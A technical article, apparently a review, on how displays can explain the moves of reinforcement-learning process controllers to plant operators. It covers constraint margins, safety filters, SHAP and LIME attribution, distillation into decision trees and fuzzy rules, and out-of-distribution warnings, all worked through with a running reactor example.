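The full method beat LIME by 54% in the greenhouse, the figure the paper emphasises. It won by only 14% on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant and the closest of the three to a refinery. Removing a component there barely lowered the score, and removing causal discovery raised it slightly. A version with only the multipliers scored 0.389 and a version with only physical reasoning scored 0.400, which doesn't support Naagarajan and colleagues' suggestion that the multipliers alone capture most of what matters in this plant.

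More likely, the multipliers weren't working properly. Solvers have finite precision, so the software needs a threshold to separate an active limit from numerical noise. The comparison used one set of parameters for all three applications. When Naagarajan and colleagues tuned the thresholds to each system, the Tennessee Eastman score rose from 0.406 to 0.880 and the building score from 0.394 to 0.894, both on data held out from the tuning. This is the most important result in the paper for anyone installing such a display. It also means the table can't show how much the knowledge graph and causal discovery add once the thresholds are right.

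Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) also rated the explanations, giving them 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. They agreed poorly with one another, and none is described as a plant operator. The method also sometimes presents a preventive move, the kind that most needs explaining, as a reaction to current conditions. The paper reports misattribution rates of up to 45% in the greenhouse and 30% on Tennessee Eastman.

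Every version of the method needs access to the optimisation problem and its limits. Controllers trained by model-free RL have no such problem to query, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave them to future work.

### What a learned controller can offer instead

The simplest replacement is a list of constraint margins along a rollout. In the reactor, the valve's margin immediately drops from four percentage points to zero, and the temperature's margin shrinks from 4 °C to 0.2 °C in half an hour. Operators can read the list easily, and producing it requires only the simulator. But a small margin doesn't prove that a limit influenced the move. A tank level that always sits near its maximum would appear on the list even if the policy ignored it.

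The opposite error is also possible. A policy trained with heavy penalties may learn to stay 2 °C below the temperature limit. It would then cut the feed by 1 t/h, and the temperature would settle at 148 °C. A display that flagged only limits with zero margin would show the valve but omit the temperature limit, which was the reason for the move.

Software can test whether a limit influences a move by relaxing the limit and running the policy again. If the reactor's policy receives the temperature limit as an input, raising the limit from 150 °C to 151 °C reduces the feed cut from 0.5 to 0.25 t/h. The difference is worth $25/h, which matches the shadow price. This works only if engineers varied the limit during training, so that the network learned to respond to it. Imubit's console lets operators change constraints, but running the policy again there would be informative only if the new limit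 is an input to the network and not just a cap on its output.

If the limit entered training only as a penalty in the reward, the policy has no input for the limit that someone could change. Raising the limit in the simulator wouldn't change the policy's cut, so the display would wrongly suggest that the limit didn't matter. Lowering the temperature reading by a degree instead gives the right answer for the reactor's simple rule, because that rule depends only on the distance to the limit. A real network may also use temperature for other purposes, such as judging how fast the reaction is running, so the false reading could change the move for unrelated reasons.

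Relaxing limits one at a time can also miss a cause, including with MPC. If a downstream cooler also restricts the feed to 9.5 t/h, relaxing either the temperature limit or the cooler's limit alone changes nothing. The display would then report that neither limit forced the cut, so it should also test relaxing pairs of limits that restrict the move to similar values.

Constrained reinforcement learning offers other signals because it counts limit violations separately from the reward and caps the count. Many versions train a second value function to estimate the violations that will follow a given move. A display could compare the estimates for the chosen move and for leaving the feed alone. But the usual estimate assumes that the policy resumes control at the next time step. In the reactor, delaying the feed cut by 30 seconds still keeps the temperature below 150 °C, so both moves would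 show zero expected violations, and the display would not show that the limit was the only reason for the cut. To be useful, the estimate has to assume the feed is held for several minutes. It will be least reliable for violations that rarely occurred in training, which are often the serious ones.

The same training often produces a multiplier. The algorithm maximises

expected reward − λ × (expected violation cost − budget),

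and raises λ as long as the policy exceeds its budget. This looks like a shadow price, but it is usually one number for all the conditions in training. Suppose engineers converted it to dollars per degree, and the reactor's temperature limit was active 10% of the time at $25/h. The display would show about $2.50/h all year, too little when the limit is active and too much when it isn't. A network can learn a separate multiplier for each plant state, but engineers would then have to check its values against re-runs or a plant model.

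A safety filter provides the clearest record. This program checks the policy's proposed move and changes it as little as possible to keep the plant's predicted state within its limits. Many filters solve a small optimisation problem, so they produce active constraints and multipliers, as MPC does. Suppose the policy opens the reactor's valve fully but leaves the feed at 10 t/h. The filter predicts 152 °C and sends 9.5 t/h to the plant. The display can then show the requested feed, the feed sent and the limits that caused the difference. The fixed rules at Yokkaichi could provide a simpler record if the plant logs each time they change a move.

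A filter's report is only as good as its plant model, and it explains only the part of the move that the filter changed. If the policy had already cut the feed by 0.3 t/h, the report would explain only the remaining 0.2 t/h. If the policy made the full cut itself, as it does in the reactor, the report would be empty. This will happen more often the better a policy has learned its limits, and an operator could easily take an empty report to mean that no limit mattered.

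## Can a display show which measurements caused a move?

Even when a safety filter's report is empty, software can rerun the policy on altered inputs and record how the move changes. Attribution methods do this systematically and divide one output, such as the reactor's 0.5 t/h feed cut, among the measurements and forecasts that went into it. A display can draw the result as a short bar chart. These methods don't need a plant model, so engineers can add them to almost any learned controller. However, there can be several correct ways to divide one move, and a bar chart rarely shows which one it uses.

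### Rates of change: gradients and LIME

The simplest method measures how much the move would change if one reading changed slightly. For a policy π and an input s_j, this sensitivity is the gradient

g_j = ∂π(s)/∂s_j,

which software can calculate directly from a neural network. In the reactor, the gradients are 0.25 t/h per degree of temperature or forecast warming and 0.125 t/h per percentage point of valve opening, the same sizes as in the pivoted gain matrix.

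A gradient describes only the effect of small changes from the present state. One minute before the warm-water forecast arrived, the reactor was 6 °C short of the point where the rule starts cutting feed, so all three gradients were zero. A display of them would have suggested that nothing affected the feed, just before the forecast caused the rule to cut it. Gradients are also hard to rank, because one is per degree and another per percentage point. If engineers scale each input by its instrument's range, temperature ranks above the valve with a thermometer that spans 100 °C but below it with one that spans 10 °C.

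LIME, the method that served as a comparison in the greenhouse and Tennessee Eastman tests, looks further afield. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it alters the inputs at random, runs the model on each altered state z, and fits a simple linear formula g to the results. For numerical inputs, the fit minimises

Σ_z exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

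where f(z) is the policy's move in state z, D is the distance from the present state x, σ sets how quickly distant samples lose weight, and Ω penalises formulas with too many terms. The coefficients of g are again rates, such as tonnes per hour per degree.

The bars depend on how widely the software samples. Suppose it varies only the reactor's temperature, with samples evenly spaced and equally weighted. Within 1 °C of the present reading, the fitted slope is 0.25 t/h per degree. Within 10 °C, the slope drops to 0.16 because the cut is zero for many of the samples. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even nearby, and suggest showing the user how good the fit is. Control policies are likely to be strongly non-linear wherever a limit starts to matter, which is also where operators most want an explanation. A display should therefore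 hide the bars when the fit is poor.

### Dividing up the half tonne: Shapley values

An operator who asks why the feed fell by 0.5 t/h may want the half tonne itself divided up. Shapley values do this with a formula from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a set N of n inputs, input i receives

φ_i = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i}) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

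*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version in which v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their present values and all the others have their values from some baseline state. An equivalent method is to switch the inputs from baseline to present values one at a time, note how much each switch changes the move, and average each input's changes over every possible order. The credits add up to the difference between the present move and the baseline move. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the popular method SHAP on this idea.

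The baseline is an ordinary day at the reactor, with a temperature of 144 °C, a valve 80% open and no forecast warming. The three inputs have eight subsets. The fifth column shows the rule's prediction of the final temperature with the valve fully open and the feed unchanged. The policy cuts the feed only if this prediction is above 150 °C.

| Inputs at present values | Temperature | Valve | Forecast warming | Expected temperature | Feed cut |
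|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144 °C | 80% | 0 °C | 134 °C | 0 |
| Temperature | 146 °C | 80% | 0 °C | 136 °C | 0 |
| Valve | 144 °C | 96% | 0 °C | 142 °C | 0 |
| Forecast | 144 °C | 80% | 8 °C | 142 °C | 0 |
| Temperature, valve | 146 °C | 96% | 0 °C | 144 °C | 0 |
| Temperature, forecast | 146 °C | 80% | 8 °C | 144 °C | 0 |
| Valve, forecast | 144 °C | 96% | 8 °C | 150 °C | 0 |
| All three | 146 °C | 96% | 8 °C | 152 °C | 0.5 t/h |

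The cut appears only when all three inputs have their present values, so whichever input switches last gets credit for the whole 0.5 t/h. Each input comes last in two of the six possible orders. Temperature, valve and forecast therefore each get one third, or 0.167 t/h.

If the baseline is instead the state one minute earlier, when the temperature was already 146 °C and the valve already 96% open, only the forecast differs. The policy made no cut then, so the forecast gets credit for the full 0.5 t/h and the other two inputs get none.

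Both charts are correct. The comparison with an ordinary day shows that the cut needed a hotter reactor, a valve with little travel left and a warning of warm water together. The comparison with the previous minute shows what triggered it. An operator who saw only the second chart could miss how little travel the valve had left. A display has to state its baseline next to the bars, for example "compared with 10:42", and letting the operator pick the moment on the trend chart would be better still. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, similarly argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the reference deliberately.

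No baseline is safe to use by default, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a neutral, uninformative one may not exist. Setting every input to zero is common, but *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) notes that an input whose present value is zero is then never assigned any credit. For example, if someone cancelled the warm-water warning and the policy restored the feed, the forecast would be 0 °C, and with a zero baseline none of the decision would be attributed to it.

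SHAP usually avoids choosing a single background state by averaging over many, but the average can hide a measurement's effect. With the valve and forecast at their present values, the reactor's policy would not cut the feed at 144 °C and would cut it by 1 t/h at 148 °C. Temperature's contribution to the present cut is +0.5 t/h relative to the cooler state and −0.5 t/h relative to the hotter one. These average to zero, even though each degree still changes the feed by 0.25 t/h.

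Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day received an average credit of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, yet it was the largest influence in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. With 100 background examples, the 95% confidence interval for its average credit ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. A console that uses a small background set to save computing time should show such intervals.

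The method matters even when the baseline doesn't change. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the present state x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Along the line from the ordinary day to the reactor's present state, the gradients are zero for the first eight-ninths. The method therefore gives temperature 0.056 t/h and the valve and forecast 0.222 t/h each, instead of a third of the total each. Such differences between methods are common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They propose that anyone publishing attributions report the assumptions behind them, and a plant should do the same for its displays.

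### The compressed-air study

The most detailed use of these methods on a learned process controller is in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which studies a tool factory's compressed-air system. The researchers modelled two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, that feed about 5 m³ of storage. They fitted the simulation to two weeks of factory measurements and trained an RL controller in it. The reward penalised energy cost, excess pressure and frequent switching. The controller received the pressure, the compressors' current levels and a demand forecast covering one, three or five steps of five seconds each, and sent setpoints to lower-level controllers.

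Bezold and colleagues explained the controller in three steps. First, they fixed the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, swept the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and plotted the controller's response. The output rose smoothly with one compressor, but with three it jumped where another machine started, much as in ordinary compressor scheduling. Next, they averaged the absolute gradients over 800 random states. Finally, they calculated SHAP values for 120 test states against a background of 1,024 random ones, and drew separate charts for nine combinations of low, normal and high pressure and demand.

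Gradients and SHAP both ranked pressure first in every configuration. The next step of the demand forecast usually ranked second, and the compressors' own levels mattered little. In the version with three compressors and three forecast steps, SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the forecast, but gradients did not.

A policy can respond strongly to extreme pressures and still respond by the wrong amount, so the strong response is weaker evidence that the policy has internalised the safety limits than Bezold and colleagues suggest. They also ran SHAP on a controller after only five training iterations. SHAP ranked a compressor's level first, which they call incorrect, but a barely trained network may really depend on that input. If so, the chart correctly showed a flaw in the controller that an operator would want to see.

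On recorded demand from one representative day, the trained controller used about 4% less energy than the factory's installed control, mostly by keeping the pressure lower. The study reports no test with operators. Its charts would need changes before anyone used them on shift, since few operators would understand a comparison with 1,024 random states.

### Cooling towers, a heated house and a dosing plant

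Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, explained a controller for a simulation of a metal-processing company's cooling system. The controller reads 36 inputs every two minutes and sets 13 outputs, which switch pumps, chillers and cooling towers and position two valves. Energy costs were 29% lower than under rule-based control in the training year and 15.7% lower in a year not used for training. The 36 inputs have almost 69 billion subsets, so the software estimated the Shapley values from samples. The detailed analysis covers one hot September day.

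For one of the two chillers, the temperature of the water returning from the factory influenced the controller most. Counterintuitively, warmer return water made the controller less likely to start the chiller, because a heat exchanger can remove the heat on its own when the return water is much warmer than the cooling-tower water entering the exchanger. Stobert and colleagues could work this out from a plot of both temperatures together. A display with one bar per sensor would leave the operator to guess, so the display should instead show the difference between the two temperatures as a single quantity.

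Electricity price and weather received little credit, but weather can still affect the plant. A hot afternoon warms the cooling-tower water, and the policy can respond to the water temperature without using the weather reading. Attribution shows which inputs the controller used, and these may not include the original physical cause of a move.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a real example of a baseline problem. An RL controller ran the heat pump and floor valves of an occupied house near Madrid for almost two weeks in spring 2026, and a SHAP analysis of the same policy used a simulation of the house. Indoor temperatures, humidity and the time and date had the most influence. The heating setpoints had almost none, because nobody changed them during the simulation. A resident reading the chart might wrongly conclude that the thermostat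 has no effect. Humidity's high influence was a more useful warning, since humidity in the real house differed markedly from the simulation, partly because people showered and left the bathroom doors open.

Similar-looking charts can also explain something other than the controller. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization*, a 2026 study of a wastewater plant, ranks inputs by shuffling each one and measuring how much worse a neural model then predicts water quality, and sludge condition ranks highest. This ranking describes the simulated plant on which the dosing controllers trained, and a controller could depend on different inputs. Explainable RL is also spreading to buildings (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*) and microgrids (Nejati Amiri and Guéniat, 2026,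 *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for resilient and battery-aware microgrid control*).

### Where the bars mislead

Plants often measure the same thing twice. Suppose the reactor's policy uses the average of two thermometers that agree. With the ordinary day as the baseline, each thermometer is credited with 0.083 t/h of the cut, half as much as the valve or the forecast, though together they still account for a third of it. The display can group redundant sensors under one bar, which the operator can expand when one instrument looks faulty.

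Some versions of SHAP even credit sensors the model ignores. They fill in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones, so an unused thermometer gets credit if its readings help predict those of one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this approach on a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten inputs, and it gave credit to all seven. An operator who trusted such a chart could send a technician to check an instrument the controller doesn't use.

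Filling in each missing input independently avoids that fault but creates states the plant can't hold. One row of the reactor's table combines 146 °C with a valve 80% open, but with the present feed and cooling water, the reactor would settle at 154 °C at that valve position. The reactor's simple rule still gives a sensible output, but a real network may not have been trained on such a state, and its output could be arbitrary. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) makes the same objection to altering the inputs of image-based RL agents. Some methods use only realistic combinations, but they can again give credit to sensors the controller doesn't use. Using a recent state as the baseline often works better. When only the forecast has changed since the previous minute, the calculation uses just two states that both occurred.

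Several MVs moving together cause a different problem. Bezold and colleagues added the SHAP values across all compressors, so an input that raises one machine and lowers another by the same amount would appear to have no effect. Stobert and colleagues explained each output separately, which avoids the cancellation but would give an operator 13 charts. Neither approach shows that the reactor's feed fell because the valve couldn't supply all the cooling. Engineers could instead convert the moves into their common effect, 4 °C of cooling. With the previous minute as the baseline, all of that cooling is attributed to the forecast, and the display can show that the valve and the feed each supply half.

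Moves made in anticipation of future conditions are the hardest to explain, because attribution can identify only inputs the policy receives. If the reactor's policy had no cooling-water forecast, it might learn to cut the feed at two o'clock on summer afternoons, when the water warms, and the chart would attribute the move to the time of day. Time and date may rank high in the Madrid house for a similar reason, and an occupant can't tell from "hour of day" whether the controller is preparing for sun, cold or something else.

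Giving the controller an explicit forecast is the most direct remedy, and the compressed-air study shows that a policy will use one. But the longest forecast in that study covered only 25 seconds, and the reactor's operator needs one that covers many minutes.

Engineers can also calculate attributions at every time step and plot them under the trend chart. Bezold and colleagues did this in artificial tests that swept demand or pressure up and down with everything else held fixed, and the attribution followed whichever input was changing. Their network also has a memory component that carries information forward from earlier steps, but the charts have no bar for it. If a pressure dip ten seconds ago caused the present move, the operator would see the move attributed to something else. Making recent readings separate inputs would fix this but would add more bars. For the reactor, a plot over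 time would show the forecast's share jumping from zero to 0.5 t/h when the warning arrived. Placing this plot under the predicted temperature paths would connect the cut to the temperature rise it prevents.

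## Can a neural controller be turned into rules that an operator can read?

Attribution explains a single move after the controller has made it. An operator preparing to take over also needs to anticipate the next move, and a short set of rules would help. Engineers can produce such rules by distillation, which means fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network. The network still moves the valves. Engineers can also give the controller a readable form before training starts, so that the rules on the screen are the ones that move the valves.

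### Fitting a tree to a network

Distillation starts by recording the states the controller visits, in the plant or on a simulator. Software runs the policy on each state and stores the measurements and the resulting move in a table. A standard algorithm then fits a readable model to the table, which could be a formula, a set of fuzzy rules or a decision tree. A tree is a series of questions, such as whether the forecast warming exceeds 4 °C, and every path through it ends in a move.

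A surrogate that fits this table well can still fail in closed loop, where its own moves determine the next state. A small error can take the plant to a state the network would never have reached. The table has no examples from there, so the next error may be larger. The DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm addresses this by running the surrogate, recording the states the plant reaches and computing the network's move in each one. It adds these examples to the table, refits the surrogate and repeats.

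Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weighting to this loop and called the result VIPER. A wrong move costs little in some states and a great deal in others, so VIPER gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected return if the network stays in control. Q(s, a) is the expected return if someone forces the move a and the network then resumes control. The weight is the loss from the worst possible move, so states where a bad move would lose more appear more often in the data used to fit the tree. On the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes (counting both questions and answers) played perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER's trees still aren't the smallest possible for their performance, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

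Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with the example of a corridor. The best route runs left almost to the end, then turns down to a reward. A policy of always going left matches the best policy everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while a policy of always going right differs almost everywhere but reaches another reward nearly as large. Counting agreements would therefore select the policy that always goes left.

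### Right in 98 minutes out of 100

The same thing can happen in the reactor. Suppose its log covers 100 minutes. For the first 98, no warm water is forecast, the temperature drifts between 144 and 147 °C, and the controller leaves the feed at 10 t/h. Then a forecast of warm water arrives, and the controller holds the feed at 9.5 t/h for the last two minutes, while the temperature stays in the same range.

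A surrogate that uses only the current temperature might produce the rule "feed 10 t/h while the temperature is below 150 °C". The rule looks sensible and matches the controller in 98 of the 100 minutes, with an average error of 0.01 t/h, but it misses the only decision in the log that an operator would ask about. If the surrogate sets the feed itself, with the cooling valve fully open, the reactor passes 150 °C after 11 minutes.

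The surrogate needs the forecast as an input, but even then it may not use it. Engineers often stop a tree from adding a branch for only a handful of examples, and two minutes of data may be too few. VIPER's weighting wouldn't help at first, because delaying the feed cut by one step does no harm in such a slow reactor, and the two important minutes would therefore get little extra weight.

The closed-loop runs correct the rule. If the feed is not cut, the simulated reactor reaches 149.8 °C after ten minutes, a state that never appears in the network's own log. Another minute without a cut would take the reactor to the limit, so this state gets a large weight. This correction works only if the simulations include forecasts of warm water, and engineers should include many more of them than an ordinary log contains.

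The display can also check the surrogate while the plant is running by comparing its move with the controller's at every step. If the controller lowers the reactor's feed to 9.5 t/h and the rule still gives 10, the display should remove the rule and show a message that it doesn't account for this move. The check can't detect when the surrogate produces the right move for the wrong reason.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measured both agreement and performance on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. For one network, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but achieved only 45.6% of the network's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action with a formula, agreed in 73.0% of states but achieved 198.4% of the network's return. In two other games, one of the networks always repeated a single action, so every surrogate matched it trivially. Agreement measured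 on a log from a steady plant can be equally meaningless.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

The formula that earned 198.4% is a poor explanation of the network because it chose a different action in 27% of states, but it would make a better controller. When a surrogate is used only as an explanation, the network still moves the valves and the displayed rules only approximate its behavior. Engineers can instead replace the network with the surrogate, so that the displayed rules control the valves. An operator can then check a move by following the rules, and an engineer can correct a bad rule directly.

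Rules that replace a neural controller need their own safety tests, because distillation can introduce faults. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which scored perfectly, as the network had. A program that searches for logical contradictions then found a case where the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss. The original network didn't fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues added one question at the top of the tree, and the program proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The simplified game had only five state variables, and an equivalent proof for a plant would need equations for the plant's behaviour.

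If the neural controller trips and the operator takes over by following the displayed surrogate rules by hand, those rules are in effect controlling the plant. Engineers should therefore test them in closed loop, even if they were intended only as an explanation.

### Fitting fuzzy rules to the plant's response

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) describes a method that approximates a controller with fuzzy rules and includes closed-loop behaviour in the fit. Fuzzy rules use overlapping categories such as "low" and "high" instead of sharp thresholds. Each rule has a linear formula, and the approximation's output is an average of these formulas, weighted by how well the current state fits each rule's conditions.

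The framework offers four levels of explanation. A sample explanation covers one state, a local explanation its neighbourhood, a domain explanation a wider operating region and a universe explanation the whole range. Software fits the universe rules to samples from the full range and builds the domain rules by combining local ones. A local fit has three steps:

1. Match the controller's moves in samples taken near the chosen state.
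2. Add samples from the whole range, because the plant may leave the neighbourhood before it settles.
3. Simulate the plant from the same starting point under the controller and under the surrogate, and reduce the difference between the two paths.

The last step minimises

(1 − Σ_d λ_d) × move error + Σ_d λ_d Σ_t (x_d(t) − x̂_d(t))²,

where x_d(t) is the path of variable d under the controller, x̂_d(t) is its path under the surrogate, and λ_d sets how much that variable counts.

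Yin and colleagues tested the steps on a cart that balances a pendulum, from 50 starting states. All the figures below are root-mean-square errors.

| Surrogate | Error in the move | Error in the pendulum's angle |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Local, after step 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| Local, after step 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| Local, after step 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |
| Domain, rules combined | 1.6 | 0.0007 |

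Step 1 made the moves twenty times more accurate than the universe surrogate's, but the pendulum's path was no closer to the original. Step 2 made the moves slightly less accurate but removed 86% of the error in the angle. Someone who judged these surrogates only by how well they predicted the next move would have chosen the one from Step 1, despite its larger error in the angle.

The pendulum was an easy test because its controller was itself fuzzy and had only two inputs. The other test used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a small wheeled robot around three obstacles. On four maps, the fuzzy surrogate reproduced 74–80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24–29% for LIME. But Yin and colleagues didn't model the direction of the turn, so the surrogate can't steer the robot, and the closed-loop evidence covers only the pendulum. The demonstrations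 follow a hypothetical engineer, and nobody has shown that the method works for a plant controller or helps an operator.

The displayed rules are also simpler than the fitted ones. The screen replaces each rule's formula with its average output, so the pendulum rule shows a single force whenever the angle and speed are both negative. In the reactor, a rule for "high temperature, high forecast and nearly open valve" might show an average cut of 0.3 t/h when the controller has just made one of 0.5 t/h. Words such as "relatively low" in a local explanation are relative to the chosen neighbourhood, so an operator would need the actual range beside them. The framework adds a language model that turns the rules into a written report.

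### How many rules a person can use

If each input has three categories and every combination gets its own rule, a controller with two inputs needs nine rules, and the reactor controller, with three inputs, needs 27. The cooling-system controller, with 36 inputs, would need about 150 quadrillion. To display the robot's rules, Yin and colleagues kept only the two or three most influential features. This makes the list readable but could remove an input that matters only rarely, such as the reactor's forecast.

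Trees grow more slowly, but they still get large when a controller sets continuous quantities. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to imitate a network that made a simulated two-legged animal run, and the tree earned 96% of the network's reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can trace any decision through such a tree, but a person can't work through it unaided. A display could highlight the path behind the latest move. In a balanced tree with 769 nodes, that path has only about nine questions. The operator could read why the controller made that move but would struggle to predict the next one.

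*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses fewer but richer rules. It divides the possible states into regions and gives each region a linear formula. It adds regions where the network's value function rates the rule-based surrogate's actions poorly.

| Task | Linear rules | Surrogate's return | Network's return |
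|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | 6 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 56 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Walking on two legs | 117 | 226.0 | 313.0 |

Choosing the regions at random took two to three times as many rules, so the value function helps keep the surrogate small. But a low score can also mean that the situation is bad whatever the controller does, and the method may then add unnecessary rules. VIPER avoids this by comparing moves within the same state.

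The rules are also long. The walking robot has 24 inputs and four outputs, so each of its 117 rules contains about 100 coefficients, or about 11,700 in total. A state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, and Deproost and colleagues admit that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight. An operator would learn much less from "the nearest centre is number 43" than from "the cooling valve is above 95%".

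Rules also need inputs that people recognise. The trees that Qian and colleagues fitted to the game Ms. Pac-Man test conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Feature 13 is a number that another network computed from the screen. Plant measurements have names and units, but these are lost if engineers compress the measurements before passing them to the policy. Qian and colleagues also asked 50 participants to work out a tree's action and scored their answers against the tree. This measures whether people can follow the rules, but not whether the rules describe the network.

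### Controllers built to be readable

If the controller itself is readable, the display doesn't need a surrogate. Saulières counts 54 works on such controllers and 34 on surrogates, although some of the 54 were not designed with explanation in mind.

The learned operating recipes of Brandner and Lucia are the closest to what operators already use. The recipe for their simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases. In the first, the controller sets how fast the feed ramps up, a temperature set point and two tuning values for the temperature loop. This phase lasts until the reactor's contents reach a chosen mass. The second phase ramps the feed again, up to a maximum rate.

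If the network fails during a phase, the operator still has the current set point and the condition that ends the phase. But the operator can't tell from the recipe why the network chose a particular temperature. The network also sets the values for each phase only when that phase begins, so the values for later steps would be blank on the display.

Recipes suit batch processes, which have natural phases. For other plants, engineers can keep the PID structure and have RL tune its settings, as in some of the research that Bloor and colleagues survey. But each PID loop connects one measurement to one valve, as *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) notes. A temperature loop, for example, couldn't cut the reactor's feed in response to a forecast.

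Affine neural networks can handle several variables at once. When MPC uses a linear plant model, engineers can solve the optimisation in advance for every state. With the usual quadratic or linear objective, the solution is a set of regions, each with its own linear formula. The reactor's rule has this form, with no cut in one region and a linear formula for the cut in the other. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks*, Braniff and Tian (2026) build a network that reproduces such a solution exactly, then improve it by reinforcement learning.

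The benchmark in simulation was a nonlinear MPC with a perfect plant model. The trained affine network's control cost was 1% higher than the MPC's on a stirred reactor, 32% higher on an extraction column and 83% higher on a system of four tanks. The best ordinary RL controller's control cost was about 2.5 times the MPC's on the reactor and 50 times the MPC's on the column, despite four times as many training episodes. On the tanks, it did slightly better than the affine network.

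The network is guaranteed to match the readable formulas only before training. Braniff and Tian add general nonlinear layers so that it can learn, and after training the original regions no longer fully determine the move. They also leave the untrained network out of their comparison, so it's unclear how much performance a plant would lose by keeping the readable version.

One compromise would be to keep a frozen copy of the original formulas and display the difference between their output and the trained controller's. The reactor's screen might show a cut of 0.5 t/h from the formula and a further 0.1 t/h from training. The operator could check the first number by hand and would know how much of the move was unexplained. If the second number grew large, the formula would no longer be a useful explanation.

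A stricter alternative is to keep the controller linear within each region throughout training. Wabartha describes the HyperCombinator, a network made of a small, fixed number of linear sub-policies that use inputs people can interpret. It needs no separate explanation model, but the restriction reduces performance somewhat. The reactor controller would lose no performance, because two formulas are enough for it.

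## How can a display warn that the controller is outside its training data?

Rules, bar charts and predicted paths can all correctly describe a controller that is operating outside its training data. Suppose the reactor's policy was trained only on forecast warming of up to 5 °C, and the forecast is now 8 °C. The policy still produces a valve position and a feed rate that look like its usual output.

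The move may still be right. If the network continues the pattern it learned below 5 °C, it cuts the feed by 0.5 t/h and the reactor stays within its limit. If its response levels off, it handles 8 °C of warming as it would 5 °C. A fully open cooling valve could absorb 5 °C of warming without a feed cut, so the network leaves the feed at 10 t/h and the reactor settles at 152 °C.

A warning light labelled "outside training data" could mean that the plant is in an unfamiliar state, that the prediction of the plant's behaviour is uncertain, or that the policy's choice is unstable, meaning that another training run on the same data would have produced a different move. Each condition needs its own calculation and a different response from the operator.

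### Distance from the training data

Process monitoring already has a way to measure unfamiliarity. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation in a set of reference data. Each new state x then gets a score t_a on each combination and a reconstruction x̂ from those scores. Two statistics follow:

T² = Σ_a t_a²/λ_a and SPE = Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²,

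where λ_a is the variance of score a in the reference data. Hotelling's T² rises when the plant moves unusually far in a familiar direction. The squared prediction error (SPE) rises when measurements stop fitting together in the usual way. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using the two together.

Suppose the reactor has two thermometers, and PCA keeps three combinations: the average temperature, the valve opening and the forecast warming. Their training means were 144 °C, 80% and 2 °C, with standard deviations of 2 °C, 8% and 1.5 °C. The present state is one, two and four standard deviations from those means, so T² is 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. If the training data were normally distributed, only 1% of states would exceed 11.3, so the display raises a flag. With a forecast of 5 °C, the highest in training, T² would have been 9, below that limit. The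 forecast contributes 16 of the 21, so the display can add the message "forecast warming 8 °C, trained up to 5 °C".

The SPE stays near zero because the thermometers agree. If one drifted to 143 °C while the other read 146 °C, the SPE would rise to 4.5 squared degrees, even though each reading alone would be ordinary.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) applies both statistics to a simulated reactor and distillation column run by conventional control loops. It sets the limits at the 99th percentile and ranks the measurements by their contribution. It also monitors the controllers' outputs, which matters because a controller can hold a temperature steady while its valve reaches the end of its travel.

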